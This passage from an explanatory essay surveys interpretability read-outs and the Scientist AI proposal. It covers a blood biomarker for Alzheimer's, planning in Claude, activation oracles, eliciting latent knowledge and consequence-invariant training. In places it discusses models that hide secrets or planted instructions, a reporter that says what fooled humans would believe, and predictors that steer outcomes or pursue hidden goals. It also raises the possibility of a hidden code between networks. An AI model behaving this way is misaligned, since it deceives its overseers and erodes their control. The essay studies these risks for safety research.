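| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's and had not systematically examined fragment length. *MethConvTransformer* (2026), from a different team, gives some reason to find the reversal plausible, since it warns that methylation signals in blood may be weaker or less reproducible than those in brain tissue.

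### What 25 people can show

If the scores of patients and healthy people followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.78 would let a doctor classify about 71 per cent of each group correctly. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 54 and 88 per cent, so the test could be nearly useless or quite good. Even at 71 per cent, about 62 per cent of positive results would be wrong in a clinic where one person in five has the disease.

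The comparison between kinds of measurement is also uncertain because the sample is small. AUROC is the share of patient-control pairs that the classifier ranks correctly, and 25 people form at most 156 such pairs. If the two groups were nearly equal in size, moving one person from the top of the ranking to the bottom could change the AUROC by about 0.08. Adding the other measurements raised it by less, from 0.78 to 0.84.

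The classifier did no better than chance (AUROC 0.51) on a separate data set of people with Parkinson's disease, so Goodfire suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The signal could also come from how the Alzheimer's groups were recruited or how their blood was handled, which would not carry over to the Parkinson's data either. The classifier also worked in a second group of Alzheimer's patients, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability shows what drives a model's predictions, but not whether it is disease biology or an artefact of data collection.

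It is also hard to say how much the interpretability tools contributed. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect disease, and Goodfire drew on their work when choosing its seven statistics, so a team without Pleiades could have tried the same idea. Goodfire describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning the tools helped choose one promising signal from a very large number. To test that claim, another team could search the same blood data for the same length of time without access to the model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues say the field needs more comparisons with methods that don't use interpretability.

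No outside group has yet confirmed the finding. Goodfire published the study on its own website. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, a Goodfire story about its customer Prima Mente that was online in April 2026, describes the biomarkers as undergoing experimental validation, with a publication to follow. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Goodfire has a large financial interest in such findings, having announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Sharkey and colleagues, one of whom works at Goodfire, warn that companies publish interpretability research selectively and often have such conflicts of interest.

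The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that Pleiades is in a clinical study at 15 UK sites. GEN also reports that Pleiades has an 89 per cent success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97 per cent when combined with protein biomarkers. Those figures are for the full model, so they are not evidence for the 11-feature classifier. The clinical study could show whether the full model helps doctors, but it would not by itself show that fragment length is the reason it helps.

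### From a feature to a treatment

Even if larger studies confirm the biomarker, a treatment would still be a long way off:

| Step | In the Alzheimer's case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Nine features that track fragment length | Read-out |
| Hypothesis | Unusual fragment lengths are a sign of Alzheimer's | People, using the read-out and cancer research |
| Check on new patients | 25 people so far, with larger groups under way | People who collect and analyse blood |
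| Experiment | Find out what process alters the fragments | Laboratory work |
| Intervention | Develop a drug that acts on a cause of the disease | Researchers, perhaps helped by agents |
| Trial | Compare treated and untreated patients | Doctors and patients |

The read-out supplied the first step and part of the second. It helps a planner identify a patient's state but contains no transition model of how treatments would change that state. A drug that restored normal fragment lengths might have no effect on the disease, because a correlation does not establish what an intervention would do.

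A better way of identifying the state could still help doctors to diagnose people earlier or choose participants for a trial. Choosing which of thousands of signals to investigate in the laboratory is also the kind of rare, costly decision for which Hubinger thought microscope AI might be competitive. But most attempts fail at later steps. WashU's *Global consortium launches AI tools to accelerate Alzheimer's research, treatments* (2026) reports that more than 99 per cent of Alzheimer's drug candidates fail in clinical trials. If better hypotheses doubled a success rate of 1 per cent, researchers would still have to test an average of 50 candidates for each one that worked.

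C-BRAIN, the consortium in that announcement, has released a tool that searches its members' unpublished data and negative results. The tool is meant to keep researchers from repeating failed experiments, but the data also record the results of interventions, so they could help future predictors.

Evo 2 has already contributed to a successful laboratory test, but without a read-out. The peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), reports experimental confirmation of DNA designed to be open or closed to the cell's machinery in chosen places. Evo 2 generates several possible continuations of a sequence, each 128 letters long. Two other networks predict how open each would be, and a program keeps the best and repeats the process. This method joins a planner to predictors, like the robot systems that search for a sequence of movements. *Semantic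 design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* also obtains new genes from a model's output, by prompting an earlier Evo model with the DNA that normally surrounds genes of the desired kind.

A model's outputs may have an advantage over its features because a laboratory can make and test a designed sequence directly. A feature is useful only after someone has interpreted it, formed a hypothesis and devised an experiment. Sharkey and colleagues say that most scientists cannot yet use microscope AI because it requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject, a combination that is rare in many fields. In the Alzheimer's study, Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team to supply the expertise it lacked.

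Sharkey and colleagues expect automation to make these methods more accessible, and some of it may come from agents. In March 2026, Prima Mente was one of two winners of a prize for agentic AI in Alzheimer's research. According to AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), Prima Mente's system combines virtual cells, on which researchers can simulate experiments, with an AI "co-scientist" called Athena. A virtual cell is a transition model, so it could supply forecasts that the blood biomarker doesn't if its predictions hold for untried treatments, which only experiments on real cells and patients can establish.

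## Language models: facts and plans read from activations

Language models learn from human-written text, including recipes, military histories and business strategies, that contains much evidence about which actions work and why. One network might therefore hold knowledge for plans in almost any field, which makes language models potentially the most useful case for microscope AI.

Language models are also the hardest case for read-outs. Their training text contains true and false claims, and a good predictor has to anticipate both. Unlike in Sokoban, researchers have no complete set of rules to check a read-out against. Anyone can also ask a language model questions in English, so, as in chess, a read-out has to add something to the model's answers. The best-studied models are not pure predictors, because developers first train them to predict text and then train them, partly with rewards,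 to act as assistants.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrives at some of its answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers trained a replacement for parts of Claude, made of 30 million features that are usually easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. The graph describes the replacement rather than Claude, so they tested its predictions by changing activations in Claude.

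In one example, Claude had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced Texas with California, it answered "Sacramento". Claude had therefore combined two facts without writing down the intermediate answer, Texas, although part of the computation skipped that step.

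In the best-known example, the prompt gave the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. Changing the same features at later words had no effect.

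They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is a small plan, because Claude selects an end point and then chooses words that lead to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

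### How far ahead the plans reach

Other researchers have found less planning with stricter tests. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as a plan only if a representation of a later word helps cause both that word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. They represent "accountant" early enough to produce "an" instead of "a", and removing the representation changes which article they produce. In rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

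In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, more clearly in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it produced the rhyme. In the others, a read-out would show a likely ending that the model was not using as a plan. *What's the plan?* reports more positive results from a simpler method, which changes the rhyme or the answer to a question by adding a direction to the activations. How much planning researchers find therefore depends partly on how they define and test it.

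Even the rabbit plan covers only seven words. A task that takes a person many hours can require hundreds of decisions, many of which depend on results that do not exist when the task begins. The rhyme studies provide no evidence that a model's activations contain a plan that long.

There is also a structural reason to doubt that interpretability tools could read a long plan from activations alone. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 became prominent in successively later layers. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before producing its next word. To reason for longer, it must write intermediate results into the text and read them back. Much of a long plan will therefore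 be in the model's written reasoning, which people can read without an interpretability tool.

### The contents that can be put into words

The main purpose of the study by Gurnee and colleagues was to find out which parts of a model's activations it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the final layer and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. The lens then calculates

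word scores = softmax( *W* · norm( *J* *h* ) ).

Here *h* is the layer's activations and *J* is the table of average effects. The function norm rescales the result, *W* is the model's output stage, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1. Averaging over many texts picks out ideas that the model could express in many contexts. The method needs no labelled examples.

Researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the unstated middle step produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

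Swaps also changed a simple decision. A prompt listed past choices between A and B, the most recent being A, and stated that the latest result had made the model happy or sad. The lens showed words like "repeat" when the model was said to be happy and "switch" when it was said to be sad. Swapping these words reversed the model's choice. The read-out showed what the model was about to do and why, but only for a one-step decision.

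The part of the activations that the lens can show accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variation, but it has a large influence on what the model can report. The researchers told the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then tried to make it name another. When they swapped only the part of the representation that the lens can show, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

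Information can still guide the model's behaviour by other routes. In one experiment, the researchers supplied a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a question about it:

| Task | Original result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
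| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The model must have represented the language in some other form to keep writing Spanish. In a similar test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width while the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked for the length of a line, the lens showed the number. So the lens may not show a fact that the model is using, and a person may have to ask the model about it first.

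Gurnee and colleagues call computations that bypass the lens "automatic", but they cannot predict which computations these will be. If a model's practical skill at a task is automatic in this sense, the lens may miss it. The basic version of the lens can also name only concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or piece of a word.

A greater limitation for planning is that the lens lists words without the relations between them. A reader can easily connect "spider", "legs" and "eight", but the fishing cooperative could not tell from a list containing "fishing", "heavy" and "depleted" which catch level leads to which stock level, let alone with what probability.

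The researchers found the same kind of structure in a model before its training as an assistant, so these results apply to predictors too. The later training added an assistant's point of view, including concern for safety while the model is still processing a user's message.

### Turning activations into sentences

Other tools express relations by producing whole sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. A user might ask, "What is this person's favorite food?" and supply activations from the model under study along with the question. The program adds each of these to the oracle's own activations at a placeholder in the question:

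*h′* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

where *v* is the activation under study, *h* is the oracle's own activation and the bars stand for length. The scaling gives both the same weight. The oracle learned from about a million examples. In some it answered questions about a model's instructions, in others it classified a text, and in the rest it predicted the words before or after a passage.

The researchers then tested the oracle on facts that the text did not state. Some models had learned a secret word and hinted at it without ever using it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. For secret instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. Other models had learned biographical facts about 100 invented people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracle correctly answered about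 14 per cent of open-ended questions for three openly available models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

These rates are low for anyone who wants to base a decision on the answers, and the oracle usually answers whether or not the evidence is good. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training and got more specific answers with fewer invented details, but report that their oracles still hallucinate frequently. They recommend asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that recur. In a version of the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, 94.3 per cent of those were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the questions had such an answer.

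A plan usually depends on several facts. If it needed five and the errors were independent, unfiltered answers at this rate would all be correct about 2 per cent of the time. With filtering, all five answers would be available in only about one case in 3,600, and in those cases they would all be correct about 75 per cent of the time.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The pair learns to minimise

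| *h* − reconstruction( description( *h* ) ) |².

This works on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, but uses text instead of a list of features. The descriptions contained enough information to reconstruct 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The researchers applied the method to the carrot couplet in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break again mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

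The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring words. They therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Errors in the details are a problem for planning because a planner often needs those details.

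Both tools also blur Olah's distinction between a microscope and an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues say that theirs gives an answer without showing the mechanism behind it, much as Google Translate gives a translation. The autoencoder's first model is rewarded for descriptions that help the second, so the two could in principle develop a private code that people misread. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and found little evidence of hidden messages because the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

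### What the model represents and what a person would believe

Even a tool that gives fluent, consistent answers could be answering the wrong question. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras would show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft, but its forecast of the footage shows a diamond.

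The owners could train a reporter, a further network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. They would train it on cases in which they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- One finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into an answer.
- The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the answer.

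The two reporters disagree only when a person would be fooled. The owners have no correct labels for those cases, so training does not favour the first reporter over the second.

The problem seems especially serious for language models because they are trained on text that people wrote. Knowing what people believe helps predict that text, so a model is likely to represent those beliefs. A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false could learn to detect common belief instead of truth. Researchers can guard against this with known misconceptions, but not with mistakes that nobody has discovered.

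One response is to do without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. They searched for a probe whose probabilities for the two, *p*₁ and *p*₂, minimise

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The probe's training loss has two terms. The first is smallest when the probabilities the probe gives to two opposite claims add up to 1, as they should. The second penalises the probe for giving both claims a probability of one half. On average, the probe was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

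However, other properties besides truth also fit the formula. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that the method can pick up a different property that distinguishes the two statements. If the text includes a character's opinion, for example, the character will agree with one statement and disagree with the other, so a probe for the character's agreement also gets a perfect score.

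In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the right answer anyway, including for questions harder than those used to train the probes. This shows that a model can represent the truth while its output is wrong, though the researchers had planted these errors and knew the right answers.

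More recent tools still have this difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that developers can train activation oracles only on questions whose answers they can obtain. Their own method does not need such answers, but its training begins with summaries written by another language model. A description can also reconstruct an activation well without separating what is true from what the model believes. When they used the method to find out whether Claude represented a situation as a test, they could not check the result directly, so they made the situation more or less realistic and confirmed that the read-outs changed as expected.

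That kind of indirect test can show that a tool is bad, but it cannot show that a good one will be right about facts nobody knows. Another approach, proposed for Scientist AI, is to train the predictor itself to separate claims from facts.

### Asking the model instead

In ordinary cases, asking a model a question often works better than reading its activations. When researchers put open-ended questions about the invented people directly to the models trained on their biographies, the models answered more than 80 per cent correctly, compared with 14 per cent for the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simple prompts work well for detecting a model's invented claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably score highly on all their tests of how informative their descriptions are.

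Read-outs are more useful when a model does not disclose what it represents, though prompting is still competitive. In the tests with secrets, the best prompting method had the model continue a message beginning "The secret is". The activation oracle matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

Bauer and colleagues describe another case that favours the read-out. They tested whether an activation oracle could explain why models sometimes abandon a line of reasoning and start again. With access to the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, higher than the same underlying model when it answered from the full text. That is still a poor score, and the researchers say that in many settings people could get the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning.

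A model's explanation of its own method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But its activations showed two parallel calculations, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other finding that it ended in 5. This supports Olah's case for a microscope, because a model that had discovered a better method than people use might describe only the familiar one when asked.

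Read-outs have already changed some practical decisions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions showed that the model had represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it answered. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found questions that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

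Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with access to the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing better multi-step decisions, since an investigation involves choosing what to examine next. However, the agents were investigating a neural network, not planning actions in the outside world.

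None of these five studies of Claude and other models measured whether people plan better with a read-out than by asking the model. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same model and the same problem, with several decisions that build on one another, and showing the read-outs to only one group. Both groups would need to be given the same amount of time, because the group without read-outs could spend it asking more questions and checking the answers.

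## Scientist AI: a predictor with planning code around it

Scientist AI is the most developed current plan for a powerful AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains its data and answers questions with probabilities but has no goals. Its intended uses were to speed up research, check the actions of AI agents and help people build more advanced AI safely. Yoshua Bengio now leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a more formal design.

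Olah wanted people to inspect a predictor's internals. Scientist AI is instead a proposal to train a predictor to state what it has learned, with written reasons. People would plan mainly from its answers rather than its activations, so it is closer to an oracle than to a microscope.

### Separating claims from facts

A language model learns to continue a press release as the company would have written it. In the training data for Scientist AI, only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run would appear as plain facts. Everything else would appear as a communication act, a record of who said what, where and when. Bengio and colleagues call this sorting contextualization. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the record "Company X stated on a particular date that its product is safe" is evidence that the company made the statement, but it leaves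 open whether the product is safe.

The central network, called the Predictor, receives a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns a probability, *Q*(*y* | *x*). Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and the data. Suppose the starting beliefs give the product a 75 per cent chance of being safe. The company would certainly call a safe product safe, and would say the same of an unsafe one three times in four. After the company's statement, the posterior is

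0.75 × 1 / (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.80.

The statement raises the probability only slightly because the company would probably have made it anyway.

The full design starts with a prior over causal models of the world, written as programs, and gives shorter programs more weight. Planning code can use a causal model to predict what would happen if an action were taken.

### The Explainer and the scaffold

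A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements. If someone asks whether a particular customer will be injured, it might propose "the product is safe". The Predictor then gives a probability for that statement and for an injury in each case. If the chance of injury is 1 per cent with a safe product and 20 per cent with an unsafe one, the answer is

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.048.

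In practice, the Explainer would propose several sets of statements and the system would average the results. Whenever a training record contains a claim, the Explainer has to include a statement about whether that claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to learn a probability for the fact itself as well as for people's statements about it.

The system can show users the intermediate statements along with the answer. For planning, this would be more useful than the single words that the Jacobian lens finds in a language model, because the statements are connected. But a written explanation can misdescribe the computation behind it, as Claude's account of its own addition did. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system uses the probabilities in the explanation to calculate the answer, and that training penalises steps that do not fit together. This reply does not cover answers that the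 Predictor gives directly, without going through the Explainer.

The design also partly addresses the diamond-in-the-vault problem, in which a reporter might say what a person watching the cameras would believe. Users could ask separately whether a guard would report that the diamond is there and whether it is there. This helps only if the second question acquires its intended meaning during training, without labels for the cases in which everyone is fooled. Bengio and colleagues expect this to happen because one underlying fact explains many reports, measurements and paraphrases more simply than a separate explanation for each, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They also accept that the network may hold knowledge it cannot put into words, so interpretability tools could still be useful.

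The last component is the scaffold, ordinary program code that selects queries for the Predictor and processes the results. For the fishing cooperative, the scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that the stock will be healthy next season after each size of catch, then compare the expected totals. The scaffold would therefore do the planning, using the transition model supplied by the Predictor.

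### Consequence invariance

A predictor whose answers affect the world can be accurate by making its own forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a World Cup footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

Bengio and colleagues try to remove this incentive with consequence-invariant training. The training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers cannot choose between saved versions based on how well they performed after release. Developers can use records of what happened after a release only as data for a later training run. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but it receives no reward for bringing about one effect over another.

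The formal definition uses shuffles, which are rearrangements σ of future outcomes that leave the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

*Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*).

A simplified version of an example in the paper shows what this rules out. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. It moves right with the probability the Predictor publishes, as long as that probability is between 25 and 75 per cent. The Predictor could publish 75 per cent whenever the marker is left of +5 and 25 per cent whenever it is right of +5. This would steer the marker towards +5, and every forecast would be accurate.

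Swapping left and right gives a mirror-image world that was equally likely at the start. An invariant Predictor must give mirrored answers in mirrored positions, so if it pushes the marker right at +3, it must push it left at −3, and it cannot steer the marker to +5 from both positions. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection against steering depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

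Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, not of the trained Predictor, because any imperfect network will make lopsided errors. They say the symmetry is hard to test from the outside, and they have not fully worked out how its formal definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

Some questions also have more than one accurate answer. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is 5 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance if the forecast is 90 per cent, because customers would withdraw their money. Training for accuracy does not favour either forecast. In the design, the scaffold chooses between them using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful one. That seems sensible, but it means the scaffold selects a forecast for its effects.

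### A guardrail decision

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm *H* is if it releases the answer and how likely if it withholds it. It compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

increase in risk = logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold).

A decrease counts as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

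In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance that the steps work at 55 per cent, and the chance that releasing this figure causes harm at 30 per cent. LawZero gives no baseline or threshold, so suppose that the harm has a 1 per cent chance without the answer and that α is 0.5. The increase is

ln(0.30 / 0.70) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75,

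so the scaffold withholds the answer. Other probabilities give different decisions:

| Harm if released | Harm if withheld | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 30% | 28% | 0.10 | Release |
| 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.69 | Withhold |

The rule counts only the risk that the answer adds, so the scaffold can release an answer when harm is already likely. The rule is also much stricter about rare harms. The scaffold releases the second answer and withholds the third, even though the second adds 20,000 times as much probability of harm.

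Small increases can also build up. If 20 answers each added 0.4, each would pass, but together they could add 8, which would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.3 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the total risk stays within a limit, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false when a doctor needs it in an emergency.

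### The safety bound

The main theorem concerns Predictors that are dangerous even behind the guardrail. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a Predictor that never answers.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. They prove that the chance of having a dangerous Predictor at any point in training is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

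The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

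They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If one Predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it underestimate this whole type of harm, the share would be at least one in a million, however many messages were involved.

The argument for a small second number is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. That makes systematic selection unlikely, but it doesn't limit how large an accidental effect could be. Nobody can yet calculate either number. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar loss. Such a search could refute the claim that they are rare by finding many, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

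The design also assumes that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail, and that nobody has chosen the data or starting beliefs to produce a particular outcome. A simpler result doesn't need the assumption about the second number. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and so becomes as safe as the posterior. This result is less useful in practice because every real Predictor will fall short of the posterior.

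The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It excludes deliberate misuse, errors that do not form a coordinated pattern, and agentic systems built on the Predictor. Leaving out uncoordinated errors is a serious omission for planning. If the cooperative receives 0.6 instead of 0.2 for the heavy catch, it will make the wrong choice whether or not a hidden goal caused the error.

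### From design to working system

Contextualization is not yet a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve, such as treating text as a communication act by default, but not how a program would do it for trillions of words. This is a large gap, because if the program marked popular errors as facts, the Predictor would learn a posterior based on them.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said LawZero's plans include two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers would train small models from scratch with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, they would fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning is faster but loses the mathematical guarantees, because the formal design does not allow developers to start from an existing language model.

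LawZero's research page lists no results from a trained Predictor. It describes three works, and the only experimental one tests whether ordinary language models can detect changes to their own activations. The page omits the 2026 safety paper, so it may be incomplete. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components, which suggests that experiments are at least under way.

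For now, the evidence for Scientist AI consists of arguments. Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of their assumptions about language. For example, researchers could check whether the Predictor gives consistent probabilities for paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in subjects where it has seen mostly the second form.

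### Whether modelling can be separated from optimisation

Hubinger argued in 2020 that a world model that can answer "what is the best action for agent A" probably runs an optimisation, because it has to find the best of A's options. The Predictor is supposed to answer such questions, since it can treat "this is A's best action" like any other statement. The signs of look-ahead inside Leela's chess network give Hubinger's argument some support.

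Bengio and colleagues allow the Predictor to contain optimisation, as long as it does not choose its predictions in order to influence what happens. A network may search for a chess player's best move and still predict honestly, provided that it would give the same answer whatever effect the answer had. This condition is weaker than Hubinger's for microscope AI, which allowed no optimisation at all. It is also more realistic, because a network that could not work out good actions would predict skilled people poorly.

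The remaining danger is that a search inside the network develops a goal of its own and distorts the answers to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would need the same rare, coordinated pattern of errors that the safety bound covers, so their reply depends on the same two unknown numbers. Their training objective separates modelling from optimisation, but they have not shown that the two stay separate inside the network.

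Moving the search into the scaffold would help with small problems. The scaffold for the fishery only has to query the Predictor about two actions and compare the totals, so the Predictor never has to find the best action. But a plan with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences, and querying the Predictor about all of them would take about 116 days at one millisecond per query. A practical system would have to use the Predictor to identify promising sequences. That would move much of the optimisation back into the network, as happened when Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the results of Stockfish's search.

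### Learning about causes without acting

The critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that only receives data would always lag behind one that can act, because observations do not reveal causes without further assumptions.

The two hospitals with identical records show how this could affect a plan. If a Predictor gave equal weight to the explanations that treatment helps and that it harms, it would forecast 63.5 per cent survival if everyone is treated and 72 per cent if no one is. These forecasts would be honest, but they would lead to the worse policy if treatment helps.

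A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. The critic answered that a system relying on what people have written would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

That answer doesn't account for how much experimental data the records contain. Bengio and colleagues also allow people or the scaffold to run new experiments and include the results in the next question, as long as the Predictor isn't trained on the effects of its own answers in the same run. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments without reinforcement learning agents.

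If people in the hospital example first ran a trial to find out which explanation was right, they could choose the better policy in either case, and expected survival would rise from 72 to about 78 per cent. People can therefore use an honest statement of uncertainty to decide which experiment is worth running, even when it doesn't settle which treatment to choose. The critic's point about speed still applies if a project needs thousands of experiments and people have to carry out each one.

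### Cost and late arrival

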